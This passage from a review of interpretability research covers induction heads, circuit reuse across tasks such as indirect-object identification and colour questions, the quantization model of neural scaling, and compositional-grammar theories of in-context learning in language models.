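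The first argument is that induction heads formed in the same window of training in which in-context learning sharply improved. Two sharp changes are unlikely to coincide by accident in so many models, and over three quarters of the final in-context learning score formed in that window. But Olsson and colleagues noted that the two changes could have a common cause, and the snapshots of the large models were too far apart to establish exact timing.

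The models were also less independent than their number suggests. Aoyama and colleagues later found that the moment when induction heads form depends on the training settings:

```
tokens seen when induction heads form ≈ e^13.26 · B^0.63 · C^0.38
```

B is the number of texts the model processes before each weight update, and C is the length of each text in tokens. For B = 16 and C = 1,024, the formula gives about 46 million tokens. Model size made no significant difference, so models of different sizes trained with similar settings should change at similar times. Agreement between a small model and a large one is therefore weaker evidence than it seems.

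### Interventions in small models

The second argument rests on a change to the architecture. An ordinary attention head matches the current token against a "key" computed at each earlier position. Olsson and colleagues let every head mix in the key from one position further back:

```
new key(j) = s · key(j) + (1 − s) · key(j − 1)
```

Training sets s to a value between 0 and 1 for each head. When s is near 0, a head can attend to a token based on the token before it, without help from an earlier layer. One-layer models with this change showed the abrupt improvement that ordinary one-layer models lack, and two-layer models with the change showed it sooner than ordinary two-layer models.

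This intervention in training bears on reading (c), that forming one mechanism makes later abilities possible. It moved the induction heads and the in-context learning score together, as the hypothesis predicts, but it also made the previous token available for any purpose, not just induction. The researchers concluded only that induction heads are the minimal mechanism for the improvement, and that larger models might also use others.

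Ablation gave more specific evidence, which Olsson and colleagues considered by far their best. They ran each small model once and stored where every head attended. Then they ran it again with one head's output set to zero and forced the other heads to attend to the same places as before. In the attention-only models, nearly all of the in-context learning score depended on induction heads, from the start of the abrupt change to the end of training.

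Forcing the attention affects how credit is divided between the two heads, because it preserves the previous-token head's main contribution, which is directing the induction head's attention. The result is therefore best taken as a finding about the pair.

In attention-only models, there is little room for an explanation of in-context learning other than induction heads. Information from earlier tokens can reach the prediction only through the heads, and once their attention patterns are fixed, the output is almost a plain sum of what each head contributes. MLP blocks make ablations harder to interpret. A block may need the output of two heads together, or only one of the two, and removing a head can also disturb neurons that made no real use of its output. In one six-layer model with MLP blocks, removing a particular induction head even changed the score in the opposite direction from the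 others. For these reasons, the evidence that induction heads account for most in-context learning is rated medium in models with MLP blocks, down from strong in attention-only models. No ablations were run on the full-scale models because the compute needed to test every head grows faster than the size of the model.

The fifth argument is that induction heads must improve later predictions to some degree, because a head that finds earlier cases and copies what came next has more cases to draw on as the text gets longer. The researchers had already deciphered the weights of a two-layer attention-only model, and they saw no other mechanism in it that could cause the improvement.

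Work by Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, also supports the small-model account. He trained similar two-layer models and replaced the heads' attention with idealised versions. In a comment published with the 2022 paper, he reported that attending only to the previous token reproduced 99 per cent of the previous-token head's effect on the loss. For the induction head, attending to exact matches and to the first token reproduced about 65 per cent, and allowing matches on two tokens added another 10 percentage points.

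*On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) reduced a small model's behaviour during training to 19 quantities. Three of them made up an induction head, and their growth drove the fall in the loss. When the researchers let only those three change, the induction head formed slightly faster. This comes close to demonstrating the causal claim directly, but only for a minimal model on an artificial task.

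### From copying to general skill

All of this concerns literal repetition, which would account for Mrs Abernathy but not for much else. To get from there to general skill, Olsson and colleagues proposed that induction heads in large models match loosely. Instead of an exact earlier A and B, the head can use a pair A\* and B\* that only resembles them:

```
strict:   [A]  [B]  …  [A]  →  [B]
loose:    [A*] [B*] …  [A]  →  [B]
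```

If the head matches words by meaning, it can follow a French sentence while the model writes the English translation. It finds the French equivalent of the last English word and moves to the word after it, which the model then has to translate. Olsson and colleagues compare this to a nearest-neighbour method, which handles a new case by finding the most similar old one. Such a method could work for many tasks if the model represents similar things in similar ways.

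Their fourth argument consists of the three heads already described, which scored as follows on random tokens:

| Head | Layer (of 40) | Prefix matching | Copying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Literal copying | 21 | 0.75 | 0.89 |
| Translation | 7 | 0.85 | 0.20 |
| Category labels | 26 (listed elsewhere in the paper as 8) | 0.94 | 0.69 |

The translation head reliably finds the right place but copies only weakly. Even on the translated sentences, it did not always directly raise the probability of the right word, and the researchers guessed that later layers complete the translation. If so, the head aligns the languages, while the vocabulary comes from other parts of the model.

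They suggested two ways in which one head could both copy and translate. Copying might be a special case of a more general rule, just as "translating" English into English is copying. Or the head might always perform the same simple operation, and copy spelling or match meaning depending on what earlier layers give it. Either way, the head would be general in the sense used here. But they had not deciphered any of these heads, and wrote that they were "not yet able to prove mechanistically" that induction heads work this way in general.

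The proposal also fits some tasks better than others. In their translation example, the prompt already contained the whole sentence in another language, so a head could look for the relevant word there. In the word list "pomme: apple, chien: dog, pain:", a head that matches the final colon with the earlier ones will attend to "apple" and "dog". These words indicate that an English noun should come next, but something else has to connect "pain" with "bread". In the program from the first section, strict copying would give the wrong continuation, because `ask("` was last followed by `height` and should now be followed by `depth`.

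The sixth argument extends the small-model results to large models by analogy. Every model with at least two layers went through the same abrupt change, formed induction heads and reached about the same in-context learning score. If large models worked differently, these measurements might show some sign of it. But large models have many more heads, which can combine across layers in other ways. The one serious alternative the researchers named is that these combinations form at the same moment as the induction heads and together contribute more to in-context learning than the induction heads do.

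Jacob Hilton, then at OpenAI, summarized the paper fairly to Quanta Magazine: "It's not purporting to explain the entire mechanism." For large models, the paper offered a correlation, a few examples and an analogy. Ablations of larger models came later. *Rethinking the Role of Scale for In-Context Learning* (2022) took its results from a model with 66 billion parameters as support for the generality of induction heads. But Aoyama and colleagues note that later work credited a different group, function-vector heads, with learning tasks from examples.

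### What the loss measure captures

The in-context learning score is an average over ordinary text, in which names, phrases and technical terms often recur. By token 500 there is much more to repeat than at token 50. The score could therefore mostly measure copying, in which case it would depend on induction heads almost by definition.

A rough calculation suggests that a small amount of copying could explain most of the improvement in loss. Suppose one token in ten at position 500 is a repeat, and copying raises its probability from 2 to 90 per cent. The loss on that token falls by ln(45), or 3.8 nats. Averaged over all tokens, that is 0.38 nats, nearly the entire observed drop. The proportions are invented but plausible, and under them translation and abstract patterns would contribute almost nothing.

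The score's behaviour across models supports the same conclusion. It was about 0.4 nats for both a two-layer model and one with 13 billion parameters, although the larger model is surely much better at picking up a task from examples. Olsson and colleagues found this puzzling and tried other token positions, with much the same result. They found that large models gain most of their advantage over small ones within the first ten tokens. The score starts at token 50, so it doesn't measure this early gain or what a model learns from a prompt as short as the French word list.

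The score is also hard to interpret because it is relative. In the small attention-only models, removing most of the heads that were *not* induction heads increased the score, probably because ordinary prediction got worse and left more room for context to improve predictions.

Other researchers used "in-context learning" to mean learning a specific task from a few examples, but Olsson and colleagues deliberately chose a broader measure that did not depend on the choice of tasks. They acknowledged that it "fails to isolate specific behaviors". Their results on small models are therefore strong evidence about the use of earlier text in general, but much weaker evidence about learning a task from examples. One way to separate the two is to train models with little reward for copying and see which abilities still develop, as researchers did in 2025.

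### Heads with more than one job

The other weakness is in the definition, because a head that passes the test on random tokens can do something else on ordinary text, and the test doesn't measure how much. *Scaling Laws and Interpretability of Learning from Repeated Data* (2022) acknowledges that in practice the definition also includes heads with more complex behaviours. Even in Scherlis's two-layer models, about a quarter of the induction head's effect was still unexplained after he accounted for matches on one and two tokens.

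The overlap also includes heads first identified on another task. *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022) identified heads in the smallest GPT-2 that move a person's name to the end of a sentence where it belongs. Most of these heads also affected the prediction of the next token in repeated random text, some by lowering that token's probability. The few heads that Feucht and colleagues found to copy both tokens and whole words are another example of the overlap.

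This complicates the use of ablation. If removing an induction head damages translation, the cause may be the loss of its matching and copying or the loss of another function of the same head. This also weakens the fourth argument. If a head both repeats random tokens and lines up French with English, its scores on those two tests can't show whether it applies one loose rule to both, as Olsson and colleagues suggested, or has learned two separate routines.

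## Shared circuits and the rival account of many separate skills (2022–2024)

Tests on repeated random tokens show what a head can do, but not what a model uses it for. From 2022, researchers traced the circuits a model uses for whole tasks, from the prompt to the predicted word. Once they had traced several, they could check directly whether different skills need the same parts.

### One sentence through a circuit

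*Interpretability in the Wild* studied how a model finishes a sentence like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The next word should be "Mary", the indirect object. The smallest GPT-2, which has 12 layers of 12 attention heads, preferred the right name to the wrong one in 99.3 per cent of 100,000 such sentences. The researchers measured its preference as a margin:

```
margin = ln P(Mary) − ln P(John)
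```

The margin averaged 3.56, so "Mary" was typically about 35 times as probable as "John". *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reran the task and found only 79.7 per cent of answers correct, probably because it used stricter scoring or different prompts.

A simple way to solve the task is to find the names, rule out the one that occurs twice and output the other. The researchers found 26 heads that do roughly this. The main groups work as follows:

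| Heads | Work at | Attend to | Pass on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duplicate-token | second "John" | first "John" | the position of the first "John" |
| Previous-token | "went" | first "John" | that "John" came just before |
| Induction | second "John" | "went" | the position of the first "John" |
| Inhibition | final "to" | second "John" | a signal to avoid "John" and its first position |
| Name-mover | final "to" | mostly "Mary" | the name itself |

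In this circuit, later heads use the induction heads' output mainly as a pointer to a position. This is unexpected because an induction head that finds an earlier "John" followed by "went" would usually make "went" more likely to come next. The researchers checked this by patching in the outputs of the induction and duplicate-token heads from other sentences. When the position information differed, the margin fell by at least 88 per cent as much as when they patched the inhibition heads themselves, compared with under 8 per cent when only the name differed. They did not work out how the induction heads convey a position.

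This supports reading (a), that different skills need the same parts, because heads that continue repeated text also help with a task where the answer isn't a continuation. The support for (b), that the same algorithm recurs, is less clear because the circuit performs the familiar matching step but uses the result differently.

The 26 heads were nearly sufficient. When the researchers replaced the output of every other head with an average, the model kept 87 per cent of its margin. But the circuit was incomplete. Removing all three name-mover heads reduced the margin by only 5 per cent, because other heads took over the copying. The researchers also searched for sets of heads whose removal affected the circuit and the full model differently, and found gaps of up to 3.09, nearly the size of the original margin.

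If the model rules out repeated names, as the account holds, repeating "Mary" should cause errors. When the researchers inserted "Mary had a good day" before the final sentence, the model ranked the wrong name above the right one 23 per cent of the time. The rate was only 0.4 per cent when the extra sentence was about John.

### The same heads on a second task

Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, looked for this circuit in Colored Objects, a task with different wording and subject matter. Each prompt gives one solved example, then lists objects such as a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter, and asks for the colour of the pencil. They used GPT-2 Medium, the next size up, because the smallest model did poorly. They first confirmed that the larger model had a similar circuit for indirect objects.

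On the colour task, GPT-2 Medium always named one of the three listed colours but chose the right one only 49.6 per cent of the time. Its induction and duplicate-token heads detected the second "pencil". Heads that Merullo and colleagues call content gatherers then carried information about the question to the end of the prompt, where mover heads copied a colour. Blocking the content gatherers' attention to the question reduced accuracy to 35 per cent, about the rate expected from guessing among three colours. Blocking random heads in the same way had no effect.

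Of the 32 most important heads in either circuit, 25 (78 per cent) were in both. The colour circuit had three content gatherers where the name circuit had three inhibition heads and a negative mover, a head that makes whatever it attends to less likely. So the two circuits use largely the same heads to detect a repeat and copy a word, but in between, the colour circuit marks the word to copy, while the name circuit marks the word to avoid.

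The inhibition heads were active on the colour task too, but they spread their attention over all the colours. Merullo and colleagues forced these heads and the negative mover to put half their attention on each of the two wrong colours. Accuracy rose to 93.7 per cent, with no new mistakes. Adjusting only the inhibition heads gave 81.5 per cent, and adjusting only the negative mover gave 78.1 per cent.

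The link between inhibition and copying seems to work the same way for names and colours. The effect on the mover heads, which the researchers had not adjusted, is better evidence of this than the higher accuracy. These heads attended less to the wrong colours, and their contribution to the right answer roughly tripled, as expected from the circuit for names. The higher accuracy doesn't mean that the model had a hidden ability to do the task, since the researchers had to know the answer to choose which colours to suppress.

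The 78 per cent figure is not typical of two arbitrary tasks. Merullo and colleagues chose the colour task partly because it seemed to need a similar strategy to the name task. They also examined a task in which the model must complete "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a later year. Of the 18 components in the circuit for that task, only 3 were also in the name circuit and 4 in the colour circuit. Of the 16 components used to name a country's capital, 4 were in both the name and colour circuits, and all 4 were mover heads. The overlap seems to depend on whether the tasks call for the same operation, although Li and Subramani later found extensive sharing between unrelated tasks.

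The result is less clear in larger models. Merullo and colleagues compared the ten heads with the largest direct effect on each task. The two tasks shared five of these heads in GPT-2 Large and none in GPT-2 XL. Yet four of the XL model's top ten heads for names also acted as mover heads on the colour task, and a fifth acted as a negative mover on both. In this preliminary comparison, the evidence for (a) weakens more with model size than the evidence for (b). This may be because larger models have room for several copies of one mechanism.

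Li, Khargonekar and Shen (2026) report more recent evidence for reuse in *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers*. They gave Pythia-410M long strings of two symbols and found heads through which the number of each symbol influenced a yes-or-no answer. They removed eight of these heads and gave the model sixteen written reports about, for instance, whether an item was open or closed. Its accuracy at judging which state had more support fell by 8.2 percentage points, compared with 0.8 when they removed random heads from the same layers. But heads chosen for one ordering of the symbols sometimes transferred badly to another, so the model did not always rely on the same heads even for very similar inputs.

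### Continuing sequences and editing strings

A copying head could plausibly be reused across tasks because copying a word requires little information about it. Continuing "February, March, April" requires knowledge of the months, but Lan, Torr and Barez (2023), in *Towards Interpretable Sequence Continuation*, found that the smallest GPT-2 uses some of the same parts to continue sequences of months, numerals and number words. Their prompts placed the sequence inside other text, such as "Kyle was born in February. Bob was born in March."

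One head in the shared circuit detects neighbouring members of an ordered sequence. It linked months in the right order but not numerals in a scrambled order. A second head carries this information to the end of the prompt, and a third attends to the most recent member. The tenth MLP block then appears to supply the next member. Removing any one of the three heads from the circuit reduced performance by 28 to 73 per cent, depending on the head and the sequence, and removing the MLP block reduced it by more than 90 per cent.

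Lan and colleagues found heads with similar roles in Llama-2-7B. They then removed the whole set of heads that mattered for one kind of sequence and tested the model on other problems. The table gives the percentage of prompts that it got wrong:

| Prompts | Sequence heads removed | Random heads removed |
|---|---|---|
| Sequences rising by 2, 3, 10 or 100 | 96–100 | 4–28 |
| Two-digit addition | 98–100 | 33 |
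| Two-digit subtraction | 92–96 | 20 |

The model evidently needs some of the same heads for sequences and arithmetic. This doesn't establish that it adds by stepping through a sequence, because both tasks would need a head that only moves numbers from one position to another.

A more controlled way to study shared operations is to train a model on tasks with known relations. Mondorf, Wold and Plank (2024), in *Circuit Compositions*, trained a small transformer of 58 million parameters to edit strings generated by a probabilistic context-free grammar. Six of its ten operations take a single string. Given A B C D, they produce:

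| Operation | Output |
|---|---|
| Copy | A B C D |
| Echo | A B C D D |
| Repeat | A B C D A B C D |
| Reverse | D C B A |
| Swap | D B C A |
| Shift | B C D A |

For each operation, Mondorf and colleagues searched for the smallest set of neuron-level activations that could perform it while all other activations were held at their averages. The copy circuit was the smallest, and most of it lay inside the others. The circuits for echo, repeat and swap could also copy, but the copy circuit could not perform those three operations. One would expect this if the model had built the harder operations on top of copying.

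The circuits could also be combined. Neither the repeat circuit nor the reverse circuit could perform the echo task alone, but their union did so with 78 per cent accuracy. Other combinations worked less well. For example, the union of the swap and reverse circuits reached only 33 per cent on the shift task.

Most pairs of circuits overlapped modestly, sharing 0.20 to 0.30 of their combined size. Some of this could be chance. The largest circuit kept 39 per cent of the activations, and two random sets of that size would overlap by about 0.24, with smaller sets overlapping less. The tests of what each circuit can do are therefore better evidence of reuse than the overlap. However, the model was trained only on closely related string operations, which made it unusually likely to reuse its parts.

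Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Unveiling Language Skills via Path-Level Circuit Discovery*, argue that skills are layered in the same way in the smallest GPT-2. They traced paths through successive layers of the model for three skills: using the previous token, induction and learning from examples. They concluded that each skill includes the simpler ones. Removing the paths for any one skill reduced accuracy to 8 per cent or less on the prompts for all three. That result fits a layered structure, but it would also occur if each removal disabled the whole model.

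### Skills as discrete units

These studies each compare a few tasks. *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) proposes a theory that covers all of a model's skills. It addresses why average loss falls smoothly as models grow, while some individual abilities appear suddenly. In this theory, models learn many separate skills, each of which is either present or absent. The paper calls these skills quanta, by analogy with Planck's packets of energy, and a quantum might be a fact, an algorithm or some other basic ability. Average loss would then fall smoothly because it combines a very large number of small jumps.

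The theory makes three assumptions. Skills are discrete, a well-trained model learns the most useful ones first, and the frequency with which text calls on them follows a power law. Let p_k be the share of predictions that need skill k, with skills numbered from the most to the least used:

```
p_k = k^−(α+1) / ζ(α+1)
```

The constant ζ(α+1) is the sum of k^−(α+1) over all k, which makes the shares add up to one. Suppose that a prediction has loss b if the model lacks the skill it needs and a lower loss a if the model has it. After n skills, the average loss is

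```
L_n = a + (b − a) · (p_n+1 + p_n+2 + …)
    ≈ a + (b − a) · n^−α / (α · ζ(α+1))
```

The second line replaces the sum with the area under the curve. The excess loss, the part above a, therefore falls as n to the power −α.

If α = 1, the three most common skills account for 61, 15 and 7 per cent of predictions. Once a model has learned the 10 most common skills, the missing ones account for 5.8 per cent. If the loss is 3 nats for a missing skill and 1 nat for a learned one, the average loss is then 1 + 2 × 0.058, or about 1.12 nats. After 100 skills, the missing ones account for 0.6 per cent and the average loss is about 1.01 nats, so learning ten times as many skills reduces the excess over 1 nat to about a tenth of what it was.

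This also gives a law for model size. If every skill takes up the same number of parameters, a model with ten times the parameters can hold ten times as many skills, and the excess loss falls with the same exponent α. The exponent for training data is smaller, α/(α+1), because the model needs much more text to see enough examples of rare skills.

Michaud and colleagues first tested the theory on an artificial problem that met its assumptions. They trained small networks on 500 tasks whose frequencies followed a power law. Each task was to decide whether the number of ones at three particular places in a string of bits was odd or even. The networks learned individual tasks abruptly, roughly in order of frequency, while the average loss fell smoothly. This confirms that the proposed process can occur, but it doesn't show that language has the structure the process requires.

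The evidence from language is weaker. Across six Pythia models, loss fell with size as a power law with exponent 0.083, but the seventh and largest model did not fit. At that rate, ten times as many skills would remove only 17 per cent of the excess loss. For some tokens the loss dropped suddenly at one model size, but for most it fell at several sizes. Michaud and colleagues interpret the more gradual pattern as many skills contributing to one prediction, which they call "polygenic", a term from genetics.

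They also tried to identify individual skills. They took 10,000 tokens that the smallest Pythia model predicted well and computed how training on each would change the model's weights. They grouped tokens with similar effects, assuming that the model used the same machinery for them. Many groups were coherent, including one for continuing numbered sequences. The exponent of 0.083 implies that a plot of group size against rank, on logarithmic scales, should have a slope of −1.08. The measured slope was −1.24, with an uncertainty of at least 0.2.

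This agreement is looser than it looks, because a slope of −1.24 corresponds to α = 0.24, almost three times the exponent from the loss curve. For the grouping, the researchers also assumed that each token depends on one skill, although they had already found this to be untrue of most tokens.

### What later work did with the theory

Michaud and colleagues wrote that their riskiest assumption was probably that *everything* a model learns is discrete. *Quiet Feature Learning in Algorithmic Tasks* (2025) partly supports their concern. In its experiments, useful internal features built up gradually before performance on the whole task suddenly improved. A skill that looks all-or-nothing when measured by task performance may therefore develop gradually within the model.

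*Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) reports another weakness in the theory, which predicts the exponent for model size well but usually underestimates how fast loss falls with further training steps. The paper proposes a "Domino" model, in which skills are learned in sequence and the exponents for model size and training steps are equal. This model seems closer to published results, though the paper does not present it as a full account either.

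The theory's most important assumption here is that skills are independent. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) criticises the theory for leaving out how skills build on one another, and adds that the theory's groups often don't match any skill a person would recognise. Michaud and colleagues had themselves suggested that the skills might form a hierarchy.

Two papers from 2026 still apply the theory to scaling, though neither checks for separate skills inside a model. *Olmo Hybrid* uses it to explain why models that mix attention with other kinds of layer might learn more skills from the same budget. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* extends it to cases where both model size and the supply of fresh text limit the number of skills.

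### How skills combine

Arora and Goyal (2023), in *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models*, start from the problem of how a model with many separate skills could use them together. In their theory, an unknown process picks several skills at random and produces a text that requires all of them. Multiple-choice questions test whether a model has understood the text. A model's competence at a skill is its success rate on questions about texts that require that skill, and its competence at a combination of skills is its success rate on questions about texts that require all of them.

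Arora and Goyal give the example "The city councilmen refused the demonstrators a permit because they feared violence." A reader knows that "they" means the councilmen. If a model is asked who "they" refers to and gives the two groups equal probability, its loss is ln 2, or 0.69 nats, while the reader's is zero. Arora and Goyal assume that such avoidable losses closely track the model's excess loss on ordinary text. Published scaling laws imply that this excess roughly halves when model size and training data both grow tenfold, so errors of understanding should roughly halve too.

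From this they derive that competence at combinations of skills improves almost as fast as competence at single skills. Ordinary text already consists of such combinations, so a model that does well on new text must be handling most of the ones that occur there.

With 10,000 skills, there are about 4 × 10¹⁴ possible sets of four. Even a tenth of these, 4 × 10¹³ sets, is far more than a training text of 10¹² words could contain. A language model competent at that tenth must therefore have learned to combine skills in ways it had never seen.

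The argument depends heavily on its assumptions, especially that the skills in a text are drawn at random and that the scaling law holds for new text. It shows what good predictions on such text would imply, but not how a model makes them. Arora and Goyal refer only to some internal process that combines skills. That process could be a general mechanism, so their theory is compatible with both accounts.

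*An Information Theory of Compute-Optimal Size Scaling, Emergence, and Plateaus* (2024) treats combination as a network problem. Two skills can work together if a chain of links connects them. In a random network, the share γ of skills in the largest connected group satisfies

```
γ = 1 − e^(−cγ)
```

where c is the average number of links per skill. Up to c = 1, the only solution is zero. At c = 1.5 the group already contains 58 per cent of the skills, and at c = 2 it contains 80 per cent. A modest increase in links can thus produce a sudden gain on tasks that combine skills, even if no new skill has appeared.

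### Arithmetic from many narrow rules

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) found that four language models do arithmetic in a much more piecemeal way than column addition, a general procedure that works for any numbers. The models were two versions of Llama 3, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J, and the paper's running example was "226 − 68 =".

In Llama3-8B, a few attention heads copy the two numbers and the operator to the final position. MLP blocks in the second half of the model then produce the answer. Only about 200 neurons in each of these blocks, or 1.5 per cent, were needed for good performance. Plots of when each neuron responded showed simple patterns. One neuron was active for subtractions with a result between 150 and 180, and raised the probability of numbers in that range. Others responded to properties of a single number, such as being even.

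No such rule can produce 158 alone, but several together can. Suppose a second neuron boosts results between 140 and 160 and a third boosts results ending in 8. Then 158 is the only result that all three boost. Nikankin and colleagues call this combination of rules a "bag of heuristics" and could assign 91 per cent of the important neurons to at least one type of rule.

They tested the account by ablation. Switching off all the neurons for one rule lowered accuracy from 95 per cent by an average of 29 percentage points on problems where the rule applied, and by less on other problems. They also used the numbers in a problem to predict which neurons should matter for it. Removing those neurons lowered accuracy far more than removing the same number of neurons for irrelevant rules.

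The four operations also relied on partly separate neurons, with about 45 per cent of the important neurons for each operation unique to it. In Pythia, the rules accumulated gradually over training, with no sign that they had replaced an earlier method. This fits poorly with a theory in which a model acquires arithmetic as one discrete skill. It fits better with one in which each rule is a small skill and a calculation draws on many of them.

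In these models, a number such as 226 is a single token, so the digits that column addition needs are not directly available. Nikankin and colleagues note that models that read one digit at a time might work differently. Another limitation is that they defined the types of rule themselves, after looking at the neurons.

Their findings can be reconciled with those of Lan and colleagues. If attention heads move numbers to where the model uses them, removing those heads will damage both sequences and sums, even if the calculations take place in different neurons. Arithmetic would then depend on general mechanisms for moving information as well as specialized ones for calculating with it.

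### Where the two accounts conflict

The quantization model often fits well with the modular account, but its definition of a skill also allows general skills. Michaud and colleagues cite the abrupt formation of induction heads as an influence on their theory. An induction head could be one of the first units a model learns, because repetition is so common.

How much of a model's work a few such units could do depends on the value of α. The formula for p_k gives these shares of all predictions:

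| | α = 0.083, from the loss curve | α = 0.24, from the group sizes |
|---|---|---|
| The most used skill | 8% | 21% |
| The ten most used skills | 22% | 50% |
| All skills after the first million | 30% | 3% |

With the first value, most prediction depends on an enormous number of rarely used skills, while with the second, ten skills handle half of it. The evidence for the theory doesn't establish which value is correct. A frequently used skill can also be narrow; for example, most of the groups that Michaud and colleagues found involved predicting the same token each time.

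The two accounts conflict mainly over whether skills are independent. In the simplest version of the separate-skills theory, each prediction needs one skill, so losing the induction heads would harm only the predictions that rely on induction. The indirect-object circuit is a counterexample because its induction heads work as part of another skill. The string-editing circuits suggest a similar dependence on copying. If many skills depend on a few early units in this way, those units matter far more than their own share of predictions would suggest.

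The order in which models learn skills won't settle this. *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (2026) cites evidence from training snapshots that models learn component tasks before the tasks that combine them. We would expect this order if the components are prerequisites. But a component is usually more common in text than any one combination that includes it, so a model that learned independent skills in order of frequency would show the same pattern. As with reading (c), only an intervention in training could distinguish these explanations.

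## Compositional grammar as an explanation of in-context learning (2023–2026)

Ordinary text seldom contains anything like "pomme: apple, chien: dog, pain:", yet models trained on ordinary text can continue such a list. In *A Theory of Emergent In-Context Learning as Implicit Structure Induction*, Hahn and Goyal (2023) trace this ability to how people compose documents. Writers reuse operations, such as naming a country's capital or converting a price into another currency, and often apply one operation to several things in a row. A model that predicts such text well has to infer which operation is being applied, and this would also let it continue a list of examples. The theory is a version of reading (d), that a property of the training text produces a skill.

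### Trees, attributes and loops

Hahn and Goyal describe documents with a compositional attribute grammar. A PCFG first generates a tree of rules, and a recursive procedure then turns the tree into text from the top down. The procedure passes attributes (the people, places or quantities that the text is about) down the branches, so different parts of a text can refer to the same thing. It can also run one branch several times, with a different attribute each time.

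A list of capitals might come from a tree that amounts to this short program:

```
for x in France, Japan, Kenya:
    write x
    write the capital of x
    write ";"
```

The output is "France Paris; Japan Tokyo; Kenya Nairobi;". The branch for capitals occurs only once in the tree, no matter how long the list is. The procedure also supplies the facts, such as Paris being the capital of France.

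The description length D of a task is the number of nodes in the tree that carries it out. If every rule has a probability of at least p_min, a tree with D nodes has a probability of at least p_min to the power D, so a task with a short description can't be extremely rare. The iteration complexity R_n is the extra length it takes to perform a task on n different objects instead of one. Formally, it is the smallest number for which the grammar always has a tree that satisfies

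```
D(task on n objects) ≤ R_n + D(task on one object) + (1/ρ) · log(p · C)
```

Here ρ is −log p_min, C is the number of ways to choose n objects, and p is the probability that the tree picks the n objects in question. If all choices are equally likely, p · C is 1 and the last term is zero. A loop like the one above then gives R_n = 1, because it adds a single node. If long lists are rarer than short ones, R_n grows with n, but only as fast as log n when list lengths follow a power law.

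### Why the average error falls

The main theorem concerns a series of n prompts. The first is just a question ("France"), the next has one solved example and a question ("France Paris; Japan"), and so on. The predictor is an ideal one that knows exactly how probable every document is and always gives the likeliest answer. On average over random choices of objects,

```
total errors on n prompts ≤ constant · (R_n + D)
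```

The constant depends on the grammar, the separator and the average length of a document, but not on the task, the number of objects in the world or n. If R_n stays at 1, the total number of errors is bounded, so the average error per prompt falls towards zero as the list grows. The average also falls towards zero if R_n grows more slowly than n.

Invented numbers can illustrate the reasoning. In Hahn and Goyal's illustration, the tree needs at most six nodes: two to name a capital, up to three to attach the country and the separator, and one for the loop. If every rule has a probability of at least one in ten, the tree has a probability of at least one in a million. Suppose the alternative is that the prompt pairs countries with cities drawn at random from a list of 200. All three pairs would then be correct by chance once in 8 million cases. After three examples, "a list of capitals"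 is at least eight times as probable as coincidence, and each further example multiplies the ratio by 200. Given "Peru" next, the ideal predictor will answer "Lima".

The proof uses this to limit the number of errors. A prompt might begin anywhere in a document, so for documents of about 100 tokens the probability falls from one in a million to one in 100 million. This is roughly the lowest probability that the predictor can give to all the right answers together. Whenever it makes an error, it gave the right answer a probability of at most one half. Twenty-seven errors would push the combined probability below one in 100 million, so the predictor can make at most 26, however long the list.

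For a list of 190 countries, that is an average error of at most 14 per cent. For a prompt with ten examples, the theorem guarantees nothing, although the comparison with coincidence suggests that three may be enough. The theorem is more useful for predicting which tasks need more examples. A task with a longer description, such as alternating between capitals and largest cities, should need more. The theorem doesn't cover how a real transformer, with limited size and data, finds the pattern, and Hahn and Goyal leave that extension open.

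### Why a context-free grammar is not enough

In a plain PCFG, a tree that applies one operation five times must contain five copies of the same branch, and no rule forces the copies to match. Each further example is as improbable as the first, so the grammar gives a consistent list no higher probability than if its examples matched by chance. Hahn and Goyal express this by setting R_n to infinity for any n above 1.

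One could add a rule to a PCFG that generates a country, its capital and then another such list, but this would help a predictor only with that particular list. Their counterexample is a task in which the answer is always the same string, whatever the question. For any fixed context-free grammar, the predictor fails if the string is long enough, for the same reason that no such grammar can generate all and only the texts that consist of a string written twice.

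The guarantee therefore comes from repeating an operation with new content, and nesting alone can't provide it. Human languages have constructions that do this, such as "Harry eats beans, and Fred potatoes", which applies "eats" to a second pair, "Fred" and "potatoes". This is the sentence type that a context-free grammar cannot handle. The result fits the bracket experiments, in which crossing pairs helped more than purely nested ones. It also means that recursion matters less than one might expect in a theory built on a recursive grammar.

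### Transformers trained on an artificial world

Hahn and Goyal tested whether real transformers behave like the ideal predictor. They invented a world of 30 objects and 10 random functions, each mapping every object to an object. They generated 500 million tokens of text about this world in each of four ways and trained models with up to 85 million parameters on the text.

The compositional text came from random scripts with loops, conditions and commands that introduce a new object through its relation to an old one. A second corpus contained only ready-made prompts for single functions. The other two corpora came from hidden Markov models, sources that move through unobserved states and emit a token from each. In 2022, Xie and colleagues used a mixture of five such sources to argue that in-context learning amounts to recognising which source a prompt resembles.

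The models trained on the five-source mixture could not solve the test tasks. Those trained on ready-made prompts could apply only a single function, while a version with a new hidden Markov model for each document did somewhat better. Only the models trained on compositional text scored above chance on every group of tasks, including tasks that combined several functions. Their accuracy was nearly perfect on the simplest tasks. As the theory predicts, tasks with longer descriptions needed more examples, and adding functions to the world made learning harder while adding objects did not.

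Hahn and Goyal removed the compositional documents that happened to look like test prompts, fewer than 0.02 per cent of the total, and the results barely changed. Removing loops from the scripts, or the command that introduces related objects, made in-context learning impossible, while removing conditions had no visible effect. Because these experiments changed the training text, their results are direct evidence for reading (d), at least in this small world.

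The models could also combine two functions that had never appeared in the same script. The hardest case was applying one function to the result of the other. Even the largest model failed when it had to answer in one step, but the smallest succeeded when the examples led it to write the intermediate result first. A second theorem predicts this success, because the predictor then needs to identify only one function at a time.

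In a three-layer model, Hahn and Goyal found a top-layer head that attended to earlier tokens with the same role as the next token. In a list of capitals, for example, it would attend to the earlier capitals. When they forced the top-layer heads to attend only to such positions, the model's predictions improved. The head matched tokens by role instead of identity, which resembles the loose matching that Olsson and colleagues proposed for induction heads in large models. Recursive grammar and induction heads may thus be parts of one explanation, in which the structure of the text leads training to favor heads that match by role.

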